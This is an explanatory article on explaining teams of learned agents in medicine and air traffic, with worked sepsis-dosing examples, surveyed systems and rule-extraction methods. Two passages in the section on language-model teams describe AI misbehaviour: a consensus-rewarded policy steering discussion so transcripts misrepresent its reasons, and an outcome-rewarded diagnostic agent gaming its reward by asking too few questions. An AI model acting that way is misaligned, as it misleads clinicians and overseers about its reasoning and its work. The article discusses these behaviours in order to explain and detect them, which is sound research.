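# Explaining learned multi-agent policies in medicine and other safety-critical domains

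## Teams of learned agents and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and the outcome for each depends on what the others do. If they share a reward, they can learn to cooperate without anyone specifying how. They learn their division of labour during training, and it is stored in neural networks. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *MAVIPER* that these networks have thousands to millions of parameters.

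Explaining a team of learned agents means giving a person a readable description of the team's behaviour that they can check against the agents. Boggess (2025) notes in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most explanation methods in reinforcement learning deal with one agent. This is a problem because a team can fail even when every member seems to behave well when examined alone.

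### A dosing problem for one agent, then two

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can lower blood pressure dangerously. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) framed the choice of doses as a reinforcement learning problem. It gave each treatment five levels for every four-hour window, where level 0 means none and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the non-zero doses in past records. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses the same five-by-five grid. In both papers, a single policy picks both doses.

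Two agents could split the grid, one for fluids and one for vasopressors. This example is hypothetical and no hospital uses it, but *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) assigns separate agents to separate treatments and tests them on patient records.

The *state* is the patient's full condition at one step. An *observation* is the part of it that an agent can see: the fluid agent might see blood pressure and fluid balance, the vasopressor agent blood pressure and heart rate. An *action* is a dose level. For the *reward*, the example borrows from Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, who gave 100 if the patient survived 48 hours and 0 otherwise, with nothing in between. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for a little less:

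$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and twelve four-hour steps, survival is worth 0.99¹¹ × 100, or about 90, at the start.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. Two functions measure how good a policy is, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives their usual definitions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If V is 80 in some state and Q for "no fluids" is 50, withholding fluids for one step lowers the expected return by 30 points, which would make this a critical state.

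Agents learn Q from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

Here y is a newer estimate, computed from the reward r just received and the value of the best action b in the next state s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards y.

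With several agents the problem becomes a *Markov game*. In the version that Milani and colleagues use, it has N agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a reward for each, and a rule for how the state changes. That rule depends on the joint action (a₁, ..., a_N), the combination of what all agents do at one step. So does each agent's Q:

$$Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = r_i + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)\, V_i(s')$$

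Here P is the probability of reaching s′ from s. In a fully cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward, so the two dosing agents share one function, Q(s, fluids, vasopressor). The fluid agent therefore has five values for "level 3 fluids" in a given state, one for each vasopressor dose its partner might choose.

If each of N agents chooses among five levels, the team has 5^N joint actions, which is 25 for two agents, 125 for three, and nearly ten million for ten. Partial views make the problem harder. One reading seldom reveals the patient's state, so good policies often need an agent's whole history of observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the worst-case difficulty of finding the best team policy as essentially doubly exponential. An explainer will rarely have a known optimal policy to compare with the team's.

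### Two sensible rules and one harmful dose

Tang and colleagues studied a shortcut that scores each drug separately and adds the scores. For the dosing grid, this cuts the numbers to learn in each state from 25 to 9, and in their experiments it helped when data were scarce. The method leaves out interactions between the drugs, and the researchers warn that it is unsuitable when a combination has the opposite effect to its parts, as when two drugs each raise blood pressure but lower it together.

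Take one state, low blood pressure, and only two doses of each drug. Set γ to 1, so that the value of a joint dose is simply the percentage chance of survival. The numbers are made up:

| | No vasopressor | High vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| **No fluids** | 40 | 70 |
| **High fluids** | 70 | 20 |

The table only illustrates what an interaction can do, and real fluids and vasopressors probably do not behave this way. Tang and colleagues do not generally expect them to interfere with each other, and cite evidence that the combination can correct low blood pressure better.

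Either drug alone adds 30 points. Adding the two gains predicts 100 for the joint dose, but the true value is 20. Fitting an additive model to all four cells with equal weight also fails. The fitted values are 60 for no treatment, 50 for each single drug and 40 for both, so a choice based on the model would be to give neither drug.

Agents that train together can learn to avoid combining high fluids with a high dose of vasopressor in two equally good ways. Suppose that when blood pressure is low, team A gives only fluids and team B gives only a vasopressor. Both teams score 70. A hospital running team A then replaces its vasopressor agent with the one from team B. The fluid agent's rule is "if blood pressure is low, give high fluids", and the new agent's rule is "if blood pressure is low, give a high dose of vasopressor". Each rule accurately describes its agent, and a clinician reading either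 one alone would have no reason to object. But a patient with low blood pressure now gets both treatments, which halves the patient's chances compared with no treatment at all.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Team A's original vasopressor agent withholds the drug when blood pressure is low, which looks like a fault when the agent is considered alone.

### Conventions, roles and a partner's habits

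"Fluids lead" is what researchers call a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate, such as a shared language. Researchers usually look for conventions through cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs and compare the pair's score with what each agent gets alongside the partner it trained with.

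The evidence on this comes from games and simulators, and it is mixed. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately on each of several layouts of Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare soup. When agents were paired with separately trained partners instead of their own, the average score fell from 214 to 96 on one layout and from 163 to 59 on another, but hardly changed on two others. The researchers then retrained the agents from starting states that had come up in mixed pairings, without ever training two different policies together. Scores with separately trained partners on the first two layouts rose to 198 and 140, so much of the original drop came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. This difference matters to an explainer, who can write down a convention as a rule but has no rule to report when an agent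 fails because its training didn't cover the situation.

Some teams perform well even when their agents did not train together. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own. Researchers therefore have to test each team to find out whether its agents depend on their training partners.

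A drop in score also doesn't show what the convention was. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, tried to identify conventions in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. For every card played, they computed the chance of failure given only what the rules guarantee, then compared it with how often plays really failed. Agents that had learned to read hints literally failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted, and agents trained to read more into hints failed up to 21.7 points less often. The researchers then blocked particular kinds of play. Blocking one kind lowered the score only slightly, because its meaning turned up elsewhere in the agents' play. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each separately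 added up to 0.77. Someone who switches off one rule at a time and sees little change could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that the team has no important conventions.

Agents may also learn different roles from those in their design document. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, compared the two in a combat simulator with attacking, frontline and support units. Based on the design, the attacker was expected to attend mostly to the support unit, and it did in four of five training runs. An earlier analysis with three runs had found the opposite. Removing one component of the network also reversed the pattern in four of five runs. Hong measured attention weights, which show where a network draws information from but do not prove what causes its actions. Even so, because the result changed with the number of runs, explaining a team from a single trained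 copy may be unreliable.

### What an explainer can observe

How the agents trained decides what evidence exists about their joint behaviour. Amato sorts methods into three arrangements.

Under fully central training and execution, one controller receives every agent's information and sets every action. For dosing, a single policy chooses among 25 joint doses. The explainer can log the complete input with the joint action and can use methods built for single agents. However, the controller needs fast, reliable communication, and its action space grows exponentially with the number of agents.

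The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the agents may share anything, including the true state and each other's policies. Many of these methods train a central critic, a network that estimates Qᵢ(s, a₁, ..., a_N). The critic is well suited to explanation because it can estimate the value of both doses together and of every alternative pair. However, it "is removed or ignored at execution time" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so a hospital that receives only the finished agents cannot query it unless the developer supplies it. Even then, its values are learned estimates, likely to be least accurate for joint doses the team seldom tried.

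In fully separate training, each agent learns alone and treats its partners as part of the environment. This training may never produce an estimate of joint value, so the explainer has to run the agents together and infer their teamwork from their trajectories. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, show why this is difficult for any team whose agents act separately, however they were trained. Each agent's trajectory holds only its own local states, actions and rewards, and without a common clock the order of events across agents can be uncertain. Similarly, if two infusion pumps kept unsynchronised logs, it could be unclear which dose came first. They argue that earlier summary methods cannot represent this uncertainty because those methods assume a single input policy.

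### Readable policies, surrogates and the scope of an explanation

There are two ways to produce a policy that people can read. The first is to restrict training to readable policies, such as short lists of rules, so that the agent itself is readable. The second is to train a neural network and then fit a readable surrogate to it, such as a small decision tree that imitates its choices. Saulières, reviewing more than 250 papers, lists 54 works that take the first approach and 34 that take the second. A newer form of readable policy is program code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing policies as code and refine them. These policies achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners on the harder version of Overcooked.

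A surrogate used to explain the network should be judged by its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the expert policy, while one used to replace the network should be judged by its own performance. Milani and colleagues intend their trees for deployment, so they judge them by results in the simulator. They also report that trees fitted to one agent at a time do not reliably capture coordination, especially when the trees are small enough to read easily. Both rules in the harmful dosing case were perfectly readable, so readability is not enough by itself either.

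Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole policy, such as how the team treats low blood pressure. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as why a patient got certain doses at four o'clock. Saulières adds an intermediate category, explanations of a particular sequence of events. Boggess and colleagues offer a summary of the team's work and answers to specific questions, such as why certain agents did not do a task.

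Local explanations can mislead when agents act as a team. In the table above, survival under the harmful pair of doses is 20. Removing the fluids while keeping the vasopressor raises it to 70, and so does removing the vasopressor while keeping the fluids. An explanation of either agent alone would therefore attribute the whole harm to that agent, even though the combination of doses causes it.

### Who is asking

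The right explanation depends on who wants it and when. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sort people by their relation to the system and by their purpose, drawing on their experience with developers, industry and regulators. Applied to the dosing team, their scheme gives roughly this:

| Who | Question | Scope and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where do the two agents work against each other, and which should change? | Global and local, during development |
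| Clinician | Why this pair of doses for this patient, and should I give them? | Local, at the bedside |
| Assessor | In which states, and for which patients, does the team become unsafe? | Global, before approval |
| Patient | Why did I get this treatment, and can I contest it? | Local, often afterwards |
| Incident investigator | Which dose or combination led to the harm, and could it happen again? | Local first, then global |

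McDermid and colleagues caution that these methods describe how a model reaches its output but do not justify that output. A justification has to go back to the people who chose the data, the reward and the trade-offs.

Studies of what people want from medical AI support the broad picture, though they cover clinical systems in general, not teams of learned agents. In workshops reported in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), regulators wanted to know where a model performs badly and which groups of patients this harms, while clinicians cared more about the data and clinical reasoning behind a model than about its inner logic. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) expect patients to prefer everyday words to the medical concepts that suit professionals. The law does not necessarily reflect users' needs. In *The Bidirectional Relationship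 Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) examined a real intensive-care system that helps coordinators decide which patients can leave the unit. They found that the EU's AI Act places duties mainly on the organisations that supply and deploy such a system, and contains little about the clinician who has to act on its output.

People may value human review of an automated decision more than an explanation of it. When participants in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) sorted transparency measures by importance, 84% called the ability to request human review essential, while 68% said the same of an account of the determining factors, documentation of the training data, and a statement of the model's confidence. Participants required more transparency before adopting systems that intervened more deeply in care, and they required the most for treatment,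 which is where a team of dosing agents would work.

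## Where cooperating learned agents are used in medicine and other critical settings

Researchers have built teams of learned agents for drug dosing, medical imaging, radiotherapy and air traffic planning. The medical teams described here have so far run only in simulators or on stored patient data. Some cooperate less than the word "team" suggests. Their agents may share part of a neural network but have no contact while they work, or they may follow a division of labour that a designer wrote. An explainer therefore needs to establish early which parts of the teamwork the agents learned.

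### Drug dosing

The sepsis system in *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* is the closest real counterpart to the two-agent dosing example. It covers six treatments: fluids and vasopressors for the circulation, anaesthetics and painkillers for the nervous system, and diuretics and dialysis for the kidneys. At each four-hour step, a root agent chooses no treatment, treatment of one organ system, or a mixture. Agents below it then choose the doses. For a mixture, each organ system has its own agent, which receives the doses recommended for the other two systems.

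The researchers designed this hierarchy with clinicians and added a rule against giving diuretics and dialysis together. The agents learned when to treat and how much to give. Those that handle mixtures learned from a shared reward through QMIX, a method that combines the agents' separate values into one value for the team. QMIX ensures that a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value, so each agent can choose its own best action and the result is still the best joint action.

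This restriction matters for interactions like that in the dosing table, where fluids raise survival without a vasopressor and lower it with one. QMIX could not represent that pattern if each agent valued its dose from the patient's state alone. The agents can avoid this problem by exchanging recommendations, because each can then assign the same dose a different value depending on what the others propose.

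The hierarchy also complicates explanation, because a fluid dose can come from an agent trained on patients who received only fluids, one trained on patients who also received vasopressors, or one that works across organ systems. A rule extracted from the first agent would describe only some of the fluid doses the system recommends.

The evidence comes from past records of 30,440 patients in a US database and 4,390 in Amsterdam; the team of agents treated no one. The off-policy estimate of mortality under the team was 10.0% in the US data, compared with 16.3% under the clinicians, and 17.3% in the Amsterdam data, compared with 21.9%. Without communication between the agents, the US estimate rose to 12.7%.

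The evidence in diabetes comes from simulation. Jaloli and Cescon (2023), in *Basal-Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes (T1D) Patients Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to set basal insulin, a long-acting daily dose, and another to set the bolus, the extra dose at meals. They trained the basal agent first, using a standard formula for the meal doses, and then trained the bolus agent alongside the finished basal agent. Only the bolus agent could adapt to the other agent, so anyone explaining the system should look for learned coordination mainly there. The agents also had different rewards, one for overnight glucose and the other for staying in range and dosing at mealtimes.

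The researchers tested the pair on ten simulated patients. In the hardest scenario, with irregular meals and reduced insulin sensitivity, patients spent an average of 78% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 59% under conventional therapy. But the conventional therapy used a fixed basal dose and preset carbohydrate ratios, so it was a fairly weak comparison for an adaptive method.

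### Scans, radiotherapy and hospital work

Anatomical landmarks are points that doctors use to align scans and take measurements. *Multiple Landmark Detection using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vlontzos, Alansary and colleagues, 2019) gave each landmark its own agent. Each agent receives a small cube of the scan, moves in one of six directions, and is rewarded for getting closer to its target. All agents share the network layers that process the image, but each has its own layers for choosing a move. For one brain landmark, the average error was 2.46 mm with a separately trained agent and 0.93 mm with agents trained together. For one fetal brain landmark, the agents trained together did no better than a single agent.

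These agents appear to exchange no information during the search, so switching one off should not change where the others go. An explainer could reasonably study them one at a time. That would not work for the system in *Communicative Reinforcement Learning Agents for Landmark Detection in Brain Images* (2020), because its agents learn to communicate with each other. They outperform earlier single-agent approaches.

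Radiotherapy machines shape their beam with pairs of sliding leaves. Leaf sequencing turns the intended pattern of radiation into leaf positions and radiation amounts that the machine can deliver, and one plan can involve more than 20,000 such settings. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Meets Leaf Sequencing in Radiotherapy*, Gao, Ghesu and colleagues (2024) assigned an agent to each leaf pair, with all of these agents sharing one policy. Once the leaves have moved, another agent sets the amount of radiation. The agents are rewarded for approaching the intended pattern, avoiding overdose, keeping the leaves from crossing, limiting abrupt changes and keeping the opening compact. On data from patients with head-and-neck or prostate cancer, the agents performed better than, or close to, a leading optimisation program. Planners can compare the resulting beam with the intended one before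 anyone is treated, which is not possible with the effects of a drug dose.

The four systems whose training is described above differ in how much contact the agents have once they are running:

| Team | Contact while running | Source of the cooperation | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* | Exchange recommended doses | Designed hierarchy, learned doses | Past records from two countries |
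| Insulin, Jaloli and Cescon | Through the patient's glucose | Bolus agent adapted to basal agent | Simulated patients |
| Landmarks, Vlontzos and colleagues | Apparently none | Shared image layers | Stored scans |
| Radiotherapy, Gao and colleagues | Through the accumulated beam; leaves move first | Shared leaf policy, designed order | Past patients' data |

*Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) cites other multi-agent work on robotic assistance in surgery, nurse rosters and the allocation of medical resources.

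### Teams of language models

Many multi-agent systems in medicine now consist of language models that write to each other, often in roles their designers set. In *EMR* (2026), a planner agent identifies the specialties relevant to a multiple-choice medical question, department agents for those specialties work on it, and a summary agent finishes the process. The system stores lessons from earlier cases and retrieves them for new ones, but the models' weights never change.

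Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which refines possible diagnoses and chooses tests, also organises models at the time of use instead of training them, according to Murphy and Saenz (2026) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. They credit this approach with making diagnosis more efficient, but that is not evidence about learned cooperation.

Other projects do use reinforcement learning. DoctorAgent-RL, for example, trains a doctor agent through conversations with a language model that plays the patient. According to Murphy and Saenz, the feedback covers diagnostic accuracy, information gathering and adherence to protocol. The patient agent helps train the doctor agent but does not work alongside it in clinical care.

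*Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) describes a system that comes closer to learned control of a clinical team. Seven agents discuss a cancer patient in up to three rounds, and a learned policy chooses a candidate treatment and how the discussion proceeds. The policy's input includes 247 clinical features, the agents' confidence scores and measures of their agreement. The developers trained the policy on episodes simulated from databases of clinical cases.

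The written messages in such teams may not explain why the agents act as they do. A message is one of an agent's outputs, and training may reward it for its effect on the score, whether or not it gives the agent's real reasons. The reward for the cancer team takes account of growing agreement as well as clinical quality, so a policy could earn some of its reward by steering the discussion towards consensus. The transcript might then look like seven specialists being persuaded by the evidence. In a team with scripted roles, the messages follow a division of labour that the designers already know, and they do not show why the underlying model treats one finding as decisive.

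In a single-agent experiment, Murphy and Saenz trained a medical language model to question simulated patients and then choose an action. When they rewarded only the outcome, the average reward often rose while the agent asked too few questions, sometimes only one. Also rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results on the diagnostic task across three training runs. The test set for that task had only two high-risk cases, so the results are weak evidence about emergencies. A transcript would show that the agent asked only one question, but not whether the answer influenced its decision. Testing that requires changing the answer and checking whether the action changes too.

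### Explaining thousands of flights

Air traffic planning provides a detailed example of explaining the decisions of a large learned team. In *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) treated each of the more than 6,500 flights crossing Spanish airspace in a day as an agent. Each sector of the airspace has a limit on how many flights may enter in an hour, and a "hotspot" occurs when planned traffic exceeds that limit. The agents' task was to remove hotspots before the day of operation, mainly by delaying take-offs.

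At each step of a simulated day, a flight adds between 0 and 10 minutes to its delay. All flights use the same neural-network policy and send no messages, but each delay changes the traffic that other flights will meet. Every flight has its own reward:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} C - D_i/D_i^{\max} & \text{if flight } i \text{ is in no hotspot} \\ -c\,T_i/T^{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Dᵢ is the flight's delay so far, Dᵢᵐᵃˣ the longest delay allowed, Tᵢ the minutes it spends in hotspots and Tᵐᵃˣ the length of the longest flight. C and c are positive constants. A flight gets no direct reward for helping others, so coordination comes from thousands of agents each trying to avoid congestion with little delay.

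On one busy day in July 2019, the agents cut the number of hotspots from 79 to about 5, and on another from 100 to 38, with an average delay of 11 to 13 minutes per flight. The measures actually used on those days left 81 and 99 hotspots but delayed flights by only about 3 minutes on average. The researchers caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but the learned plans relied on much more delay.

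To explain the decisions, Kravaris and colleagues built a surrogate from 11 decision trees, one for each possible delay. They ran the trained network through 400 simulated episodes, with many random actions at first so that the data would cover unusual situations. They recorded the value the network gave to each delay and trained each tree to predict the value of its delay. The surrogate chooses the delay with the highest predicted value.

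Each prediction follows a path of conditions through a tree. The researchers present the path for the chosen delay as the arguments for it, and the path for another delay as the arguments against. In one example, a flight added one minute to its delay. The path for that choice included the flight's involvement in three hotspots, the time of the first, and the 19 minutes the flight would spend in its first sector. The path for adding nothing included which sectors held the first two hotspots and when the second would occur. Both paths included the time of the third hotspot and the minute of delay the flight already had, so the researchers excluded those conditions and treated the rest as the arguments for and against.

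The trees do not fully support that reading, because a path lists the conditions that led to an estimate but does not show whether each condition raised or lowered it.

Surrogates trained on single days matched the network's choice of delay in 90% to 97% of cases. One trained on four days matched it in 94% and 92% of cases on two days outside its training data. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. On the day with 100 hotspots, fewer than a quarter of flights received a delay of five minutes or more, so a rule that never added a delay would probably also match the network most of the time.

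The explanations were also long. The trees were 24 to 28 levels deep after training on one day and up to 35 after four. Each path explains only a single step, and one flight's 100-minute delay accumulated over 23 separate additions. A path also does not identify which other flights caused a hotspot. A flight that was originally in no hotspot could still be delayed because changes to other flights had created a new hotspot. To help people trace such effects, the team built displays that show hourly traffic in each sector, compare successive versions of the plan, and let users open the arguments for a chosen flight.

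Spanish air traffic staff tried these tools in realistic simulations. They consulted the detailed explanations while learning the system but much less during operational exercises, except when a solution was especially complex. They wanted explanations that combined many decisions, preferably by sector. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that flow managers already trust a program that allocates delays because it solves the problem, even though they cannot see how it works. The staff expected to come to trust the new system in the same way, through continued use.

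Valle and colleagues also tested a second learned system, which helps controllers keep aircraft apart over the next ten minutes. It displayed each predicted conflict with a ranked list of possible instructions, but had no separate explanation component. Controllers considered the display sufficient for decisions they had to make quickly.

*XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023), a later method, trains an interpretable model during learning instead of fitting a surrogate afterward. It performed similarly to the standard network on three versions of the same traffic problem.

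### What medicine adds to the task

Kravaris and colleagues could simulate the same day of air traffic thousands of times. An explainer could change one flight's delay, run the day again and see which hotspots appeared. In medicine, nobody can go back and give a patient the rejected dose to see what would have happened. Past records show only the results of treatments that clinicians gave, and a simulated patient responds only as its designers' model predicts.

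There may be no agreed right answer to compare an agent's recommendations with. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent on the records of 950 patients. They scored its recommendations against the oncologist's choice but gave substantial credit to equivalent alternatives, because several treatments can be defensible for the same patient.

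The patient's record also gives only a partial picture of their true condition. In the system built by Chen and colleagues, an agent that requests a missing item receives the most similar one available. An explanation based on the request would then misstate what the agent received, although the error can be traced in the log of retrieved items. An explanation that lists only the latest readings also leaves out part of the input if a policy uses past observations. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes a single-agent system that summarises both past and current observations. It was trained on 47,144 intensive-care stays.

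Medical outcomes often arrive long after the decision, so developers add quicker signals to the reward. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* describes an earlier sedation project that rewarded stable vital signs and good ventilation, using records only from patients who had been successfully discharged. An explanation that such a policy chose a dose to steady the heart rate could be correct without providing any evidence that the dose improves survival. The sepsis team's reward combines survival with changes in organ function and blood lactate, so an explainer would need to establish which of these led to a particular dose.

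Finally, a clinician shares control with the agents. The policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) recommends fluids and a vasopressor as a single action, chosen from 30 pairs. If two agents recommended them separately, a clinician might accept one recommendation and refuse the other. Similarly, air traffic staff who applied only some of the proposed delays found that the partial plan did not always work. A bedside explanation of the dosing agents should therefore include what they predict if the patient receives only one of the two treatments.

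## Extracting rules from recorded behaviour

The air traffic surrogate learned from the values that a neural network gave to each possible delay. People explaining a team's behaviour often have only the trained agents and a log of what each one observed and did. Several methods turn such a log into a readable description, such as a graph, a ranked list of rules or a short logic program. The evidence on these methods for teams comes from games and simulators, while the medical evidence concerns single policies.

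### What to log and how to describe it

The log should record the agents running together after training, because an agent may act differently with an unfamiliar partner. It should also include unusual situations, as the air traffic log did.

For the dosing agents, past patient records could partly replace a simulator. An explainer can feed the recorded states to both agents and log the doses they choose. This log can support rules about which doses the agents would choose, but not about the effects of those doses.

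The log also has to be long enough. Suppose the fluid agent gave high fluids on 8 of 10 visits to a state. Even if the visits were independent, its true rate could plausibly lie between about 50% and 94%. With 800 out of 1,000 visits, the range narrows to between about 77% and 82%.

The choice of predicates probably matters most. Exact readings seldom repeat, so an explainer groups states by predicates such as "blood pressure is low" before counting anything. States that satisfy the same predicates count as one state, and the explanation omits any other difference between them.

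For example, suppose the fluid agent can see whether a vasopressor is running, and the log contains 150 steps with low blood pressure (the numbers are invented):

| Low blood pressure and... | Steps | High fluids given |
|---|---|---|
| no vasopressor running | 100 | 90 |
| vasopressor running | 50 | 5 |
| **both cases merged** | **150** | **95** |

The agent's caution is obvious when the rules include a predicate for the vasopressor. If that predicate is left out, the agent seems to give high fluids 63% of the time, and the best single rule is "if blood pressure is low, give high fluids". This rule led to the harmful double dose when a hospital swapped one agent.

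*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) defines predicates only over what an agent can observe. This is a sensible precaution, because a reading that the agent never received cannot have directly influenced the dose it chose, however closely the two correlate in the log.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph is a map of an agent's behaviour. Each node is a combination of predicates, and each arrow is an action that took the agent from one node to another. The explainer estimates the probability of each arrow by counting:

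$$P(s', a \mid s) = \frac{\text{times action } a \text{ in } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{visits to } s}$$

Adding up the arrows for one action gives the probability that the agent chooses it in that state.

Domenech i Vila and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, built such graphs for agents trained on five layouts of the simulated kitchen Overcooked. They used ten predicates, most with several possible values, to describe what each cook was holding, the state of the pot, the direction of the nearest onion, dish and other objects, and the partner's position. These predicates give 37,324,800 possible states. The researchers logged 1,500 episodes per layout, which at 400 steps an episode would cover fewer than 2% of those states.

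The method uses the graph to answer three questions. To predict what the agent will do in a set of states, it averages the agent's action probabilities there, giving more weight to states the agent visited more often. To show when the agent takes a certain action, it lists every state where that action is the most likely. To explain why the agent did not take an action, it finds similar states where the agent usually does and reports which predicates differ. In one case, the agent did not move up, and the comparison showed that it moved up in a similar state where the nearest soup was in that direction. The researchers admit that this output is arguably not an explanation in itself, and that they could not always see a reason for the agent's choice.

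The researchers built four graphs for each layout, each with more information about the partner than the last. To test the graphs, they turned each one into a surrogate and let it play. In an unfamiliar state, the surrogate used the probabilities from a state that differed in one predicate, or acted at random if there was no such state.

The researchers conclude that predicates about the other agent are crucial when the task requires cooperation. This conclusion rests mainly on one layout, where neither cook can reach everything needed to make soup and the surrogates needed the partner's position to score well. In most of the other layouts, the surrogates did not need information about the partner, although knowing its position often improved their scores or made them steadier. Dosing resembles the layout that requires cooperation because the right amount of fluid can depend on the vasopressor.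 An explainer for dosing should therefore include the partner's dose from the start.

How the surrogate uses the probabilities also matters. A "greedy" surrogate always takes the most common action, while a "stochastic" one chooses each action as often as the original did. Greedy surrogates outscored the original agents in two layouts but failed in a third, where stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals. The researchers recommend the stochastic version for explanation. A surrogate that outscores its original clearly behaves differently, but so can one with an equal score. In the group's earlier work on balancing a pole on a cart, the original agent succeeded in 78.65% of trials and the surrogate in 78.16%, but the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26.

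A basic policy graph covers only the next step. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds possible goals, such as delivering soup. A person proposes the goals, and the method calculates how strongly the agent appears to be pursuing each one at any moment. If much of the behaviour fits none of them, the person proposes other goals or changes the predicates. The method needs only partial observations of states and actions, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing the agent's network or reward. The goals are still a human interpretation, which the auditor can check against the log.

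### Ranking rules with MARLeME

*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) starts from rules written by a person and uses the agents' recorded behaviour to work out which rules take priority. The paper tests this on RoboCup Takeaway, a simulated football game in which three learning agents, the takers, try to win the ball from four keepers with hand-written behaviour.

Each rule, called an argument, has the form "if this condition holds, this agent should take this action". Two examples are "if taker 1 is closest to the ball holder, taker 1 should tackle" and "if keeper 3 is far from all takers, taker 1 should mark keeper 3". Each taker has 17 arguments, which came from earlier research on the game.

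Arguments can conflict. In the terminology of the field, two arguments "attack" each other if they recommend different actions to the same agent or the same action to different agents. The method then ranks the arguments separately for each agent:

1. At each logged step, it finds the arguments whose conditions hold and separates those that recommend the agent's actual action from those that do not.
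2. It draws an arrow from every argument that agreed with the agent to every argument that did not, or adds 1 to the arrow's weight if it already exists. The result is a *preference graph*.
3. It deletes all arrows with a weight below a threshold, p. This is meant to remove cycles, such as one argument ranking both above and below another.
4. It puts the arguments in an order that respects the remaining arrows, a procedure called topological sorting. Where the arrows leave the order open, it follows a default order supplied by the user.

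Suppose a person writes three arguments for the fluid agent:

- **A:** if blood pressure is low, give high fluids.
- **B:** if the patient has already retained a lot of fluid, give no fluids.
- **C:** if a vasopressor is running, give low fluids.

An invented log contains these cases in which exactly two of the conditions held:

| Conditions that held | What the agent gave | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
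| A and B | None 30 times, high 4 times | B→A 30, A→B 4 |
| A and C | Low 20 times, high 6 times | C→A 20, A→C 6 |
| B and C | None 12 times, low 3 times | B→C 12, C→B 3 |

With p = 10, the three remaining arrows are B→A, C→A and B→C, which give the order B, C, A. With p = 5, A→C also remains and forms a cycle with C→A, so no order is possible. With p = 15, B→C disappears, and the user's default order decides whether B or C comes first. An explainer should report p and the default order along with the ranking, since part of the ranking may come from the user rather than the agent.

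To choose an action, the model collects the arguments that apply and ignores any attack by a lower-ranked argument on a higher-ranked one. It accepts every argument that has no remaining attacker, discards any argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats until nothing changes. The accepted set is called the *grounded extension*. If blood pressure is low and a vasopressor is running, A and C apply. C ranks higher, so the model chooses a low dose of fluids. If the patient has also retained a lot of fluid, B defeats both and the model chooses no fluids.

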